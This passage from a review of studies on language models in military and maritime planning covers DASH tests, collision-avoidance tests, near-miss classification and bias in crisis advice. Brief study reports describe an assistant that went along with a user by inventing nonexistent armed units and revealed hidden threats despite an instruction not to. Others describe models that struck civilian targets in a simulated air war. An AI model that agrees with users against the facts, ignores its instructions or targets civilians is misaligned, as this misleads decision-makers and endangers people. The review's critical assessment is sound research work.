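The 97% in DASH-3 is for the best of the tools, which came from half a dozen companies, while the 48% is for the human participants as a group. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems included protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. They worked under deliberate time pressure, with an hour and about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing. The company behind the best tool had put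 all the briefing data into a consistent form and "translated all the narratives" for its software. Some of the 97% therefore comes from careful human preparation, which a crisis may leave no time for. A fairer comparison would have given the human participants the same tidied data. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

These accounts don't establish that the tools were language models. Officials spoke of AI tools, algorithms and "microservices", small programs that each do one job. Ohlund did say that his team observed no hallucinations, but the word in The War Zone's headline did not come from Claude. The call for the 2026 events, as copied by FedOps (2026), invites many AI and automation approaches. The rate of several thousand solutions an hour suggests a program that works through combinations of aircraft and weapons more than it suggests a language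 model, but this is a guess, and some teams may have used language models for part of the job. DASH is good evidence that software can draft tactical options quickly, but it doesn't show how well language models do it.

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for reaching an executable plan. If all the steps took equally long, a tool that did this one instantly would shorten the whole process by about 8%. Scale AI claims a much larger gain, 36% faster planning, for Thunderforge, the planning system it is developing for the Pentagon. No independent figure seems to be public. "36% faster" could mean 36% less time or 36% more work per hour, which is about 26% less time. More importantly, it is unclear whether the measured time includes correcting the drafts.

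### An assistant that got in the way

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested with human participants whether fast suggestions help the people who receive them. Four of the five researchers work for CAE, which sells simulation systems, and the fifth works for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

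Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, guarded a simulated waterside site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They faced five threats in the easy sessions and 14 in the hard ones, ranging from attackers to lost civilians. Each person did both kinds of session with and without the assistant, which combined three OpenAI models. At the start, o1 wrote an overall plan with help from US Army manuals. The faster o1-mini used that plan to suggest a next step whenever something happened, and GPT-4o answered the participants' questions.

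In the hard sessions, participants investigated 84% of the threats without the assistant (about 12 of 14) and 67% with it (about nine). The share they fully dealt with hardly changed, at 42% without it and 41% with it, and response times showed no clear difference. Eye tracking suggests that participants investigated fewer threats because reading the assistant's text took time away from watching the simulation. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the text, and about a quarter less time watching the simulation than without the assistant.

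The researchers thought most of the suggestions were credible but did not measure their accuracy. They found that the assistant made up some details. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. When a participant asked for more armed units, it confirmed that more were available, although its prompt listed only one. It could also reveal threats that had not yet appeared, despite an instruction not to.

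The participants were novices, and the task was simple enough that they may not have needed advice. Some of the reported variance statistics don't match their significance levels, but the direct comparison behind the fall from 84% to 67% is consistent. CAE had no commercial reason to exaggerate the failure of its own assistant. A newer model might give better advice, but participants would still have to read it while a boat approached the site. The same model might be more useful if staff consulted it hours earlier, when they have time to read.

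### Officers' analysis and agency recommendations

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared how three models and six officers analysed the same ten battle scenarios, with names, dates and places removed. The officers ranged from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years' service. For each scenario, the researchers had listed 30 facts about what happened and why. Annotators marked which of these facts each answer contained, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The score (F1) combines the share of an answer's claims that were correct with the share of the listed facts it included, and a perfect answer gets 1.

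A captain scored highest, at 0.893. The colonels averaged 0.879 and the second lieutenants 0.848, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.874, OpenAI's o3 0.865 and DeepSeek R1 0.806. Every officer and model named the right winner every time. In the case described most fully, the officers were better at reading terrain and the models were better at tracing knock-on effects. Terrain makes many plans infeasible, so the models' weakness at reading it matters more for drafting than the small gap in scores suggests.

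These scores are less reliable than they look. The researchers ran each model five times on every scenario and scored only the fifth run. They write in one passage that they chose the fifth run in advance, and in another that they chose it because its reasoning was the most complete. If they picked it for quality, the models' scores are too high. The scenarios come from a maker of wargaming miniatures. At least two of the ten "historical battles" never took place, including a 1977 clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany, and the details of those battles come from a game designer.

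Even if the list of facts were perfect, this method would test analysis rather than drafting. The prompts asked the models to propose opening strategies, but answers earned points for matching what happened, so a plan better than the real commander's would have earned no extra points.

A test of recommendations for civil agencies comes closer to measuring whether anyone could act on the output. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, collected 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. They gave models the evidence from each report and asked for recommendations, then had specialists in public policy rate 240 of GPT-4o's. These scored about 2.9 out of 3 for coherence and about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence, but the specialists considered only about 60% of them actionable, meaning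 that an agency could put them into practice.

Two people had already picked out the relevant evidence from each report, which is a large part of the work in a real investigation. The paper gives no matching figure for recommendations written by humans, so it is unclear whether 60% is poor by an agency's usual standard. The ratings do show that a recommendation can be well written and relevant without being usable, and that experts can tell the difference. Automatic scoring was less helpful because none of the measures agreed closely with the specialists. Adding a worked example to the prompt made the recommendations slightly worse, while instructions written by specialists improved them.

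### How a draft fails

The island evacuation described earlier shows how a sensible-looking plan can fail. Suppose the draft has the large ship make two trips from the pier. The ship needs 20 hours to arrive and 5 to load, then 16 to reach the mainland, 4 to unload, 16 to return and 5 to load again, so it would be ready to leave for the second time at hour 66. The cyclone arrives at hour 72, and the harbour closes 12 hours before a cyclone, so the ship would have to leave by hour 60. Each step in the schedule is reasonable on its own, and the error shows only when someone adds up the hours and compares the total with the harbour rule, which is in another document.

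A language model can do this addition and keep track of units, but nothing forces it to do either. A draft might send the only helicopter to collect hospital patients at 08:00 and, three pages later, have it scouting the beaches at 08:00. Each sentence is plausible on its own. COA-GPT's format makes double-booking easier to catch, but only because each unit has one command for the whole battle. A real helicopter has a dozen tasks in a day, with refuelling in between, so the check has to compare times as well as unit names.

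Models often invent assets because of how people phrase their requests. The participant in the CAE and Dstl study wanted more armed units, and the assistant agreed. A planner who writes "use the second patrol boat to cover the north beach" may get a well-written paragraph about a boat that doesn't exist. The model continues the text it is given, and in its training data requests are very often followed by text that goes along with them.

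Drafts can also violate constraints that are in the prompt. In the CAE and Dstl study, the prompt included an instruction not to reveal future threats, and success in enforcing it seemed to depend on which model the researchers used. Other constraints never reach the prompt because experienced staff take them for granted. Claude's infrared weapon may be an example, whatever kind of software chose it, since someone who has worked with infrared sensors thinks of cloud without a reminder.

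A set of well-written courses of action can still fail if the options are too similar. A commander who asks for three might get "Operation Safe Harbour", "Phased Maritime Extraction" and "Rapid Pier Lift", each with a different paragraph on risk. If all three put the same ship alongside the same pier, and the water there is two metres too shallow, they all fail. COA-GPT's prompt requires the model to explain how each option differs from the others, but a model can write a convincing explanation of a trivial difference. A better check is to list the ships, places and times in each option and compare them.

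### The arithmetic of long plans

The calculation used earlier for 20 points of doctrine also applies to the steps of a plan. If a plan has 30 independent steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%. For a 90% chance of getting every step right, the model would need to get each one right about 99.65% of the time.

By the same calculation, if the DASH-3 plans had 30 steps, the staff's 48% would correspond to getting each step right about 97.6% of the time, which is careful work. The best tool's 97% would require about 99.9% per step. Either the plans were much shorter than 30 steps or the tool was very reliable at each step, perhaps because it calculated distances and fuel instead of generating them as text.

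The 98% is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured accuracy step by step. The 55% also assumes that errors are independent, whereas errors in a real plan often share a cause. With the same accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless plan can be anywhere from 40% to 98%. It is 98% if the only error is a wrong figure for the ship's draught, which spoils every step in 2% of plans. The chance falls to 40% if errors never coincide, so that each flawed plan has exactly one.

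Counting flawless plans can also be too strict, because it treats a misspelt call sign and a missed high tide as equal errors and ignores that staff correct some errors. If they caught three-quarters of them, leaving each step right 99.5% of the time, the chance of a flawless plan would rise to about 86%. The count can be too lenient when steps that are each correct don't work together, as in the evacuation schedule that ran past the closing of the harbour. Because later steps build on earlier ones, accuracy measured on single questions may not hold at step 25.

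Extra drafts help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If each of three drafts has a 55% chance of being sound and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is about 91%. If all three depend on the same pier, that chance can be as low as 55%.

### When drafting with a model saves time

People who have used models for planning often value them as a way to get started. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described the tools' output as "a solid starting point to build from". Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models in staff wargaming, and credits them with faster, deeper and more rigorous analysis of courses of action. Another Small Wars Journal article, on a wargame at the college in November 2025, claims that AI helped students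 get through more work and helped novice planners apply doctrine. Both accounts come from teaching, where a bad plan leads only to a discussion. The benefit to novices is plausible, since a model can supply the structure and vocabulary they lack, but novices are also the least able to tell when a draft won't work.

A draft saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing one. The staff in DASH-2 wrote three options in 16 minutes. If an officer needs two minutes to check each option, checking the machine's ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their own. The extra options may still be worth having, but they would not save time.

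Models look more promising for drafting long operations orders. Much of an order is standard structure and repetition, which takes people days to write but much less time to read. A model can also turn one approved course of action into separate instructions for 15 units, and an officer who already knows the plan can compare each instruction with it. The model saves less time when the draft contains new facts, because the officer then has to find the chart, tide table or maintenance record for each one, which is most of the work of planning.

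## Planning at sea: collision rules, routes and safety records

Maritime planning is hard for a text model because it requires more than knowing the written rules. Under the COLREGs, ships' duties depend on their positions, their headings and whether they can see each other, so an officer has to work out the geometry before knowing which rule applies. Weather can also change the rule. When two ships meet in fog and cannot see each other, neither can count on the other to keep clear. Traffic can rule out the textbook answer, since turning to avoid one ship may create a risk of hitting another.

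The rules also use phrases such as "safe distance" where a program needs numbers. Breaches of the rules were the largest contributing factor in 513 reported collisions, according to an analysis cited in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). Engineers have tried for decades to turn the rules into code, but *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) lists interpreting them as a continuing challenge. Language models seem suited to this task because they can handle ordinary language.

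### One crossing encounter

Suppose own ship, the mariner's term for the ship one is on, steers north in clear weather at 12 knots (nautical miles an hour). Another power-driven vessel, 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, steers west at the same speed.

With own ship at the origin, the other ship's position is (4, 4), in miles east and north. Seen from own ship, it moves at (−12, −12) knots: 12 knots westward because of its own engine, and 12 southward because own ship is heading north. The time to the closest approach is

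t = −[4 × (−12) + 4 × (−12)] / (12² + 12²) = 96 / 288 = 1/3 hour

After 20 minutes, own ship has gone 4 miles north and the other ship has gone 4 miles west. Both are at the same point, so the closest distance is zero. Officers can also recognise the collision course without arithmetic, because the other ship stays 45 degrees off own ship's starboard bow as it gets closer, and a steady bearing with a shrinking distance means the ships are on a collision course.

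In *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025) treat a ship on a collision course between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard as a crossing ship. Under Rule 15, the vessel with the other on her starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, must not cross ahead. The officer's ship must therefore give way to a ship in that sector. Rule 17 requires the other ship to hold her course and speed, though she may act if the officer's ship doesn't give way.

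Small changes to the description produce quite different encounters:

| Change | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Time (minutes) | Who passes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | Collision |
| Other ship makes 10 knots | 0.5 | 22 | Own ship |
| Other ship starts 5 miles north | 0.7 | 22.5 | Other ship |
| Own ship turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.5 | 16 | Other ship |
| Own ship turns 30° to port at once | 1.5 | 27 | Own ship |

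The last two rows matter most for testing. Both turns leave the ships a mile and a half apart, but the turn to port takes own ship across the other's bow, which she should avoid under Rule 15. A test that measures only distance would score the two turns equally.

### The right rule with the wrong geometry

A model can quote Rule 15 correctly and still give the wrong advice. If own ship is steering north and the other ship is heading west, the model might mistake the other ship's heading for its position, place it on the port side, and advise own ship to stand on. Or it might add the two speeds as if the ships were meeting head-on and predict a collision in 14 minutes instead of 20. A small change in the scenario can also reverse the correct answer. If own ship steers south and the other ship starts 4 miles east and 4 south, still heading west, the other ship is on own ship's port side and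 has to give way. A model that has learned to associate "east" with "starboard" will get this wrong.

It helps to score each step of a collision-avoidance decision separately, as instructors already do with people. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a system in which a trainee officer must identify the dangerous vessel, then report how close it will come, how long until that point, the collision risk and a recommended action. An instructor can then see which step went wrong. A test of a language model could use the same report form, and a calculator could check the distance and time.

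### The collision tests

Researchers at Chalmers in Sweden and partner institutions were among the first to explore whether language models could help officers resolve complex traffic situations. Their earlier project had found severe limitations in conventional collision-avoidance programs. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez Heres and Sjöblom) reported that changing a program's settings changed what the ship did, so other ships might find an autonomous vessel hard to predict. The follow-up, *COLREG 3* (Sanchez Heres, Weber and colleagues, 2024), was a pre-study of models like ChatGPT and GPT-4. *CORALL* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem) describes the pre-study as tests on fixed scenes, without a simulation of how the encounter would develop, and says that it pointed to a need for retraining. A fixed scene can show whether a model names a sensible action at one moment, but not whether the ships would then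 clear each other. The pre-study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old.

Silwal and Dubey (2025), in *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?*, gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude five multi-vessel scenarios. They used three levels of prompt detail, ran ten trials under each condition, and measured collisions, distance travelled and compliance with the rules. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek's performance depended on how clear the prompt was. All three fell short on following the COLREGs, so, much as in the table above, avoiding a collision did not always mean obeying the rules. This matters in traffic because other officers plan around the turn they expect, and a safe but unexpected turn can create another problem.

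Agyei and colleagues built CORALL, a system in which ordinary software computes each ship's closest approach and a risk score, then passes the figures as text to GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Once a second, the model identifies the collision rule that applies and chooses between turning to starboard, turning to port, and keeping course and speed. Ordinary software then plans the path and steers. In 22 standard simulated encounters with one to three other ships, the ship controlled by CORALL avoided a collision every time.

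The team also measured how often the model's decisions were correct in two of the encounters. The full system got 96.7% right in a head-on meeting and 85.0% right with three other ships, one to overtake and two crossing. The paper does not identify who decided what counted as correct. All the published percentages match whole numbers of decisions out of 60, so each is probably based on 60 decisions. Removing parts of the risk score did not change the head-on result but lowered the other to 80%, a drop of three decisions if there were 60.

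Agyei and colleagues suggest that the model makes up for missing risk figures by working from the geometry. It may also simply favour a common answer. In all three decisions that the paper prints, the model tells the ship to give way and turn to starboard. This is correct in many encounters, so a program that always turned to starboard might have scored well too. The team did not include one for comparison.

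The printed decisions are also the best available evidence that the model can get the geometry wrong even when it has the right rule. In the two decisions involving several ships, it justifies its turn with figures for the wrong ship. In one, with two other ships, it gives the second ship a risk of 0.65, but that is the first ship's score, and the software had supplied 0.62 for the second. The turn may well have been right in both cases, but an officer using the explanation to check it would have relied on the wrong ship's figures.

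In the printed head-on decision, the software gave the model a time to closest approach of minus 9.24 seconds. A negative time means that the ships have already passed their closest point, but the model's output was an immediate turn for a head-on encounter, which the researchers describe as correct. The software contributed to the error because the published procedure ignores the sign of the time when it computes risk, so a ship that passed nine seconds ago scores as high as one due in nine seconds. Using ordinary software for the arithmetic removes one source of error, but somebody still has to check the software's output and whether the model uses it properly.

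CORALL's turns also look late under Rule 8, which requires action "in ample time" and with good seamanship. Under the published formula and settings, the model's order has no effect on the steering until the other ship is within half a nautical mile. In the head-on encounter, the ships close at 35 knots, which leaves about 51 seconds to avoid a collision. The risk score is also slow to rise. In the crossing encounter worked out above, it would stay at a third of the maximum from the start until four minutes before the collision. Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that no expert mariners have validated the manoeuvres, and that the simulation used idealised sensor data and predictable ships.

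They also list formal checking of the rules as future work. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) shows how this could be done by writing the crossing, head-on and overtaking rules as logical formulas. Under these formulas, once an encounter has lasted a set time, the ship must make the required turn within a time limit and remove the collision risk within a longer one. A program could check every simulated run against the formulas and catch a turn that avoids the collision but comes too late. Somebody would still have to choose the time limits, because the rules don't state them in numbers. The formulas may also conflict when several ships are involved, since a ship can have a duty to give way to one vessel and to stand on for another.

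### Planning routes for unmanned vessels

Bad plans are easier to catch in route planning than in collision avoidance, because there is time to reject them. Ud Din, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model*, used GPT-4 to plan dock inspections for a small robot boat. The model received the operator's instruction and the positions of the boat and docks, then returned a list of steps, such as going to a point and taking a picture. Ordinary software found a path around obstacles and steered. If the boat could not get through, the software reported the reason and GPT-4 made a new plan.

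The team tried three missions on a simulated lake with four docks and compared the planned points with the boat's actual track. They report no success rate, had no outside judge and did not test compliance with the COLREGs. Their results show that the pieces work together, which is a reasonable aim for a first paper, but a port authority couldn't use the results to estimate how often such a plan would fail.

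The model's explanation in the printed example is also unreliable. It describes a route to two docks as the shortest that visits all the docks, although the lake has four. The mission may have called for only two, but the explanation would still be wrong. Four docks can be visited in only 24 orders, so a few lines of ordinary code could measure them all. GPT-4's useful contribution was turning an operator's sentence into a list of steps.

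*LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (Ud Din, Akram and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's earlier work by having a model plan for a drone and a boat together. Two robotics experts scored each plan out of 100, with 20 points for a valid format, 40 for the order of the tasks and 40 for the conditions that must hold before each task starts. The team then ran the plans in a simulator. The figures here are averages of the published success rates.

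| Model | Three simpler inspections, % successful | Two joint drone-and-boat inspections, % successful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 39 | 23 |

(The paper's text gives higher success rates for the joint inspections, apparently because it quotes averages over all five tasks.)

These are old models, and current ones would probably do better. The drop on the joint inspections is still informative, because coordination requires keeping track of who is where and what must happen first. Gemini did about as well as the best models on the simpler tasks, but its success rate fell by more than half on the joint inspections. A buyer who tested it only on the simpler tasks would have badly overestimated its ability to coordinate.

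On the three simpler inspections, the experts gave every model except Llama 100 for correctness, yet between 3% and 15% of those models' runs failed. Some of those failures may have come from the simulated vehicles rather than the plans. Either way, reading a plan didn't reveal everything that could go wrong when the drone carried it out. Staff face the same difficulty when they assess a course of action on paper.

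### Traffic, warnings and the work ashore

Two research teams have adapted small language models to make forecasts that shore-based traffic services could use. *AIS-LLM* (2025) describes a model that predicts a ship's track, flags unusual behaviour and estimates collision risk. Its average position error was 0.43, about 10% lower than the best earlier method's 0.48. *ShipTraj-R1* (2026) reports a final position error of 0.000311 on one data set, less than half that of an earlier language-model method. The improvement came from the training, since the same model did clearly worse without it.

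These are good forecasting results, but the ShipTraj-R1 team overstates them by saying that better forecasts minimise the risk of collision. A forecast reduces risk only if a traffic officer gets a useful warning from it and a ship acts in time. Comparing predicted tracks with recorded ones doesn't measure either. The AIS-LLM team wrote its own test for the model's explanations because it found no existing benchmark for maritime text.

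Processing written navigation warnings is a more natural use for a text model. Dharma (2025) reported the launch of an eight-month project in which the UK Hydrographic Office and the company Marine AI would adapt a language model to turn official sailing directions and radio warnings into structured data for autonomous ships. A program can easily catch some conversion errors, such as a position that falls on land or a closure that ends before it starts. It would be much less likely to catch an omitted exception, such as one allowing small craft into a closed area.

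None of these studies tests a model on planning a search, on dividing sea areas between fishing, wind farms and shipping (marine spatial planning), or on planning a port's berths and traffic. Port inspection by drone is a different task from port planning. Results from collision tests would apply to these tasks only to a limited extent. Much of a search plan can be scored by calculation, because it depends on the measured sweep width and on where a drifting object may have gone. A marine spatial plan mostly can't be scored this way, because the fishing fleet and the wind farm may both have a good case and no formula can decide between them.

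### Near-miss reports and the experts' labels

The best-documented government work ashore concerns safety records. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) describes how the US agency used language models to sort reports of near misses, events that could have become accidents. Eight shipping companies had supplied 19,161 records from 2020 to 2024, in widely differing formats. The models had to read each account and choose its causes from a fixed list. The agency could compare their choices directly with people's because the task was classification, rather than question answering as in the work on Korean and British accident reports described earlier.

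Maritime experts labelled the causes in 200 randomly chosen records for comparison with the models' answers. The agency tested two models, Llama 3.2 and Maverick, which is more than 100 times larger. It counted a record as a match if the model named at least one cause that the expert had named.

| Model and prompt | At least one match |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, list of causes only | 46–53% |
| Llama 3.2, with descriptions of the causes | 50–58% |
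| Llama 3.2, with descriptions, grouped causes and worked examples | 56–63% |
| Maverick, grouped causes and a task description | 69–79% |
| Maverick, grouped causes and examples, selected serious events only | 78–92% |
| The same, with the reports' titles and short descriptions | 83–94% |

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks in the table. Grouping cut the list from 23 causes to 11, which makes a match easier. It combined carelessness, complacency, distraction and fatigue as "mental lapse", although a company would treat a tired crew differently from a careless one. The last two rows cover only selected events with the potential for serious harm, so they are not directly comparable with the rows above.

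The measure is also lenient when a few causes dominate. The model attributed 53% of events in the whole collection to procedural problems and 51% to equipment failure. If the experts' labels had similar frequencies and the two causes occurred independently, a program that gave both labels to every record without reading it would match about 77% of the time. Maverick with a task description matched 69–79% of the time. The agency also defines a stricter measure, precision, which is the share of the model's labels that the experts also gave, and such a program would score much lower on it.

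A sample report shows how extraction can produce extra labels. Someone moving a chair on the bridge bumped a switch, three watertight doors closed, and two of them cut through electrical cords. The extracted causes were carelessness, poor communications, poor design, poor planning and failure to follow procedure. The first four are defensible, but the account doesn't name a procedure that anyone broke, and its writer recommends adding a new procedure. With five labels, the record could easily count as a match even if the fifth is wrong.

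The agency's most striking figure, a 98-percentage-point gain, measures how many records list a cause. Experts working by hand had recorded causes for about 2% of the records, and the model did so for nearly all of them. The gain doesn't show whether those causes are correct. It was a good sign, though, that the process left the vessel type and equipment blank for one company instead of inventing them, apparently because the accounts gave too little detail.

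One expert could review and correct an average of three reports an hour, each with 24 fields. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimates that this rate could double if a model filled in the fields first, which would cut the work for the whole collection from about 6,400 hours to 3,200. This saving is estimated rather than measured, and it assumes that correcting a model's labels takes half as long as choosing them.

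Using a model to sort old safety reports is safer than using one to advise a ship 20 minutes from a collision, because a single wrong label hardly changes a total drawn from 19,000 records. But consistent bias would distort the total. If a model tends to choose "procedural issue" whenever an account is vague, the totals will overstate procedural problems, and companies may write more procedures when the actual problem was crew fatigue.

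## Consistency and bias in advice on crises

An official in a crisis usually acts on a single recommendation, whereas safety reports can be judged in bulk. Suppose a commander asks a model whether to start the island evacuation tonight or wait for a second ship, and gets a sensible argument for going tonight. The commander can't tell from that answer whether the model would argue for waiting if asked again. The model may nearly always favour the bolder option, or it may have agreed with the commander because the wording of the question revealed which answer the commander wanted.

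A model's advice can vary at random, lean towards using force or follow the user's stated preference, and a test that finds one of these faults can miss the others. Asking the same question many times exposes random variation but not a steady lean towards force, because the lean appears in every run. To find that lean, testers have to change the countries in the question or compare the model's choices with people's. They can detect agreement with the user only by changing the stated preference and keeping the facts the same.

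### Why one answer says little

Random variation enters when the software picks each token. A setting called temperature (T) controls how often it picks a less probable one. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that at the decisive word, the model gives "tonight" a probability of 60% and "wait" 40%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks in those proportions, so two officers who ask separately get opposite advice 48% of the time. At 0.2, the probability of "tonight" rises to 88%. At 0, the software always picks "tonight".

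Lowering the temperature makes the advice more consistent but no better. At temperature 0, the commander sees a firm recommendation and no sign that another option was almost as likely. A slight rewording that shifts the probabilities of the two options from 60/40 to 45/55 would then reverse the advice every time. A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) cites studies in medicine, education and professional testing in which consistency and correctness were only weakly correlated.

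Role instructions, such as telling the model to advise a president, can change its advice because they change the text on which every output probability depends. An update can also change the advice because it changes the model itself. When GenAI.mil moves its users from GPT-5.4 Terra to GPT-5.6 Terra, an officer who repeats last month's question gets an answer from a different model. The new model may not be more stable. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reports that a growing body of research finds that larger and more capable models are not necessarily more stable.

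### The 2024 inconsistency study

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) say they were the first to measure how much language models' free-text advice varies in a wargame. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models to recommend a course of action to the US president in a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait.

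Earlier studies had models choose from a list, which makes answers easy to count. Free text is harder to compare because two answers can give the same advice in different words. The team used BERTScore, which uses a smaller language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. It then pairs each token in one answer with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. The team subtracted the result from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.

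To find out what a score means, they made controlled edits to a set of ordinary answers. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the wording gave 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. That threshold is less reliable than it looks, because each edit changed only one thing. Two answers written from scratch differ in both words and order, and if those effects add up, the answers could score 0.25 even though they mean the same thing.

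The team ran 20 simulations for each model at the default temperature of 1, collecting 20 answers in each simulation and comparing all 190 pairs. Answers from all five models varied far more than synonyms or rearrangement would explain. GPT-4 varied most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini varied least.

For example, one pair of GPT-4 answers has a score of 0.73, which measures how much their content differs. The first answer proposes talks through the United Nations, stronger protection for the naval task force and the withdrawal of a destroyer for repairs. The second proposes a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to the other government, $200 million for automated defences and permission to use flares and other non-lethal means. An official would issue different orders on each, but both involve the UN and are meant to avoid a fight. The score doesn't distinguish between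 answers that propose different but compatible measures and answers that disagree on whether to go to war.

Lowering the temperature reduced the variation in the OpenAI models' answers, but even at 0.2 it stayed above the team's threshold. The team then set the temperature to 0 and varied the prompt. Twenty versions with the same meaning but different wording produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2 for most of the models, and much less than a temperature of 1. Another 20 versions, which changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it was advising, produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 for most of the models.

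According to the paper's abstract, equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than sampling does in most of the models. The detailed results support this only for the larger prompt changes, and only when compared with sampling at the lower temperatures. The team also acknowledges that a different crisis may deserve a different answer.

Replacing the country names with colours made little difference for most models, so the variation did not come from attitudes to China or the United States. The answers became more alike after the scenario moved on to a misfire that caused Chinese casualties. The team's explanation is that fewer responses were reasonable at that point. If so, the earlier answers varied partly because several responses were reasonable, and not only because the models were inconsistent.

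All five models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the free-text test on current ones. The closest newer studies use different designs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats each question with the answers in random order, adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios and uses real states as the decision-makers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures variation between identical runs separately from variation caused by irrelevant changes to the prompt. It covers current frontier models and OpenAI models back to GPT-4, so it can show whether more capable models answer more consistently.

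### Advice that leans towards force or towards a country

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models for consistent biases. The team was from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company developing Thunderforge. They used 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, but its neighbour considers the matter settled. The model has to advise the first country either to accept the border or to move troops into the disputed area. The team varied the pairs of countries in the scenarios, using Germany and France or Iran and Iraq, for example, to produce 66,473 questions.

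Differences between models were statistically significant only in the escalation scenarios. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more restrained advice. The team set the Qwen, Llama and Mixtral models to always give their most probable option, so random sampling cannot explain how often those models recommended force.

The advice also depended on which country received it. When the only options were force or no force, three models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern mostly held when the team kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared.

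A difference between countries isn't necessarily an error, since a human adviser would also treat Germany and France differently from Iran and Iraq, and the team had no correct answers to score against. But an official who doesn't know that the advice varies by country may take it as a judgement on the facts, when the country's name accounts for part of it.

The options offered can also affect how escalatory a model appears. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked escalatory when it had two options, but with three it mostly chose the middle one, a threat of force. Even a model's rank can depend on the test. *The Prompt War* (2025) asked models about military interventions and found Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most hawkish of those compared. It also found that models differed a lot in their average willingness to intervene but responded to much the same considerations, above all public support and the chance of victory.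 A navy could not safely use one of these rankings to choose a "cautious" model.

### Civilian targets in a simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models respect the legal rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. In each simulation, one model controlled all six unnamed countries in an air conflict. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Three models each played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

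| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.5 | about two-thirds | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | about one-third | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.9 | about one-sixth | 14.8 |

Six countries choosing three actions at random on each of 14 turns would make about 42 civilian strikes. The models made far fewer, so they distinguished between kinds of target. A legal adviser would still be concerned, since a single strike on a hospital is a breach. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes, which can be lawful depending on the military advantage and the likely harm to civilians.

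Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, using averages from three past events of the same kind. These estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall says these figures are only good for comparing models, because real casualties depend on the time of day, warnings and many other factors. The rise could come from the models' growing tolerance of harm, or from six copies of one model retaliating against each other.

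The study found little evidence of regional bias. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 chose 1.8 times as many strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and about 1.6 times as many in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 also struck more dual-use targets in Eastern Europe. With ten simulations per model and region, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

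### Nuclear crises and the effect of a deadline

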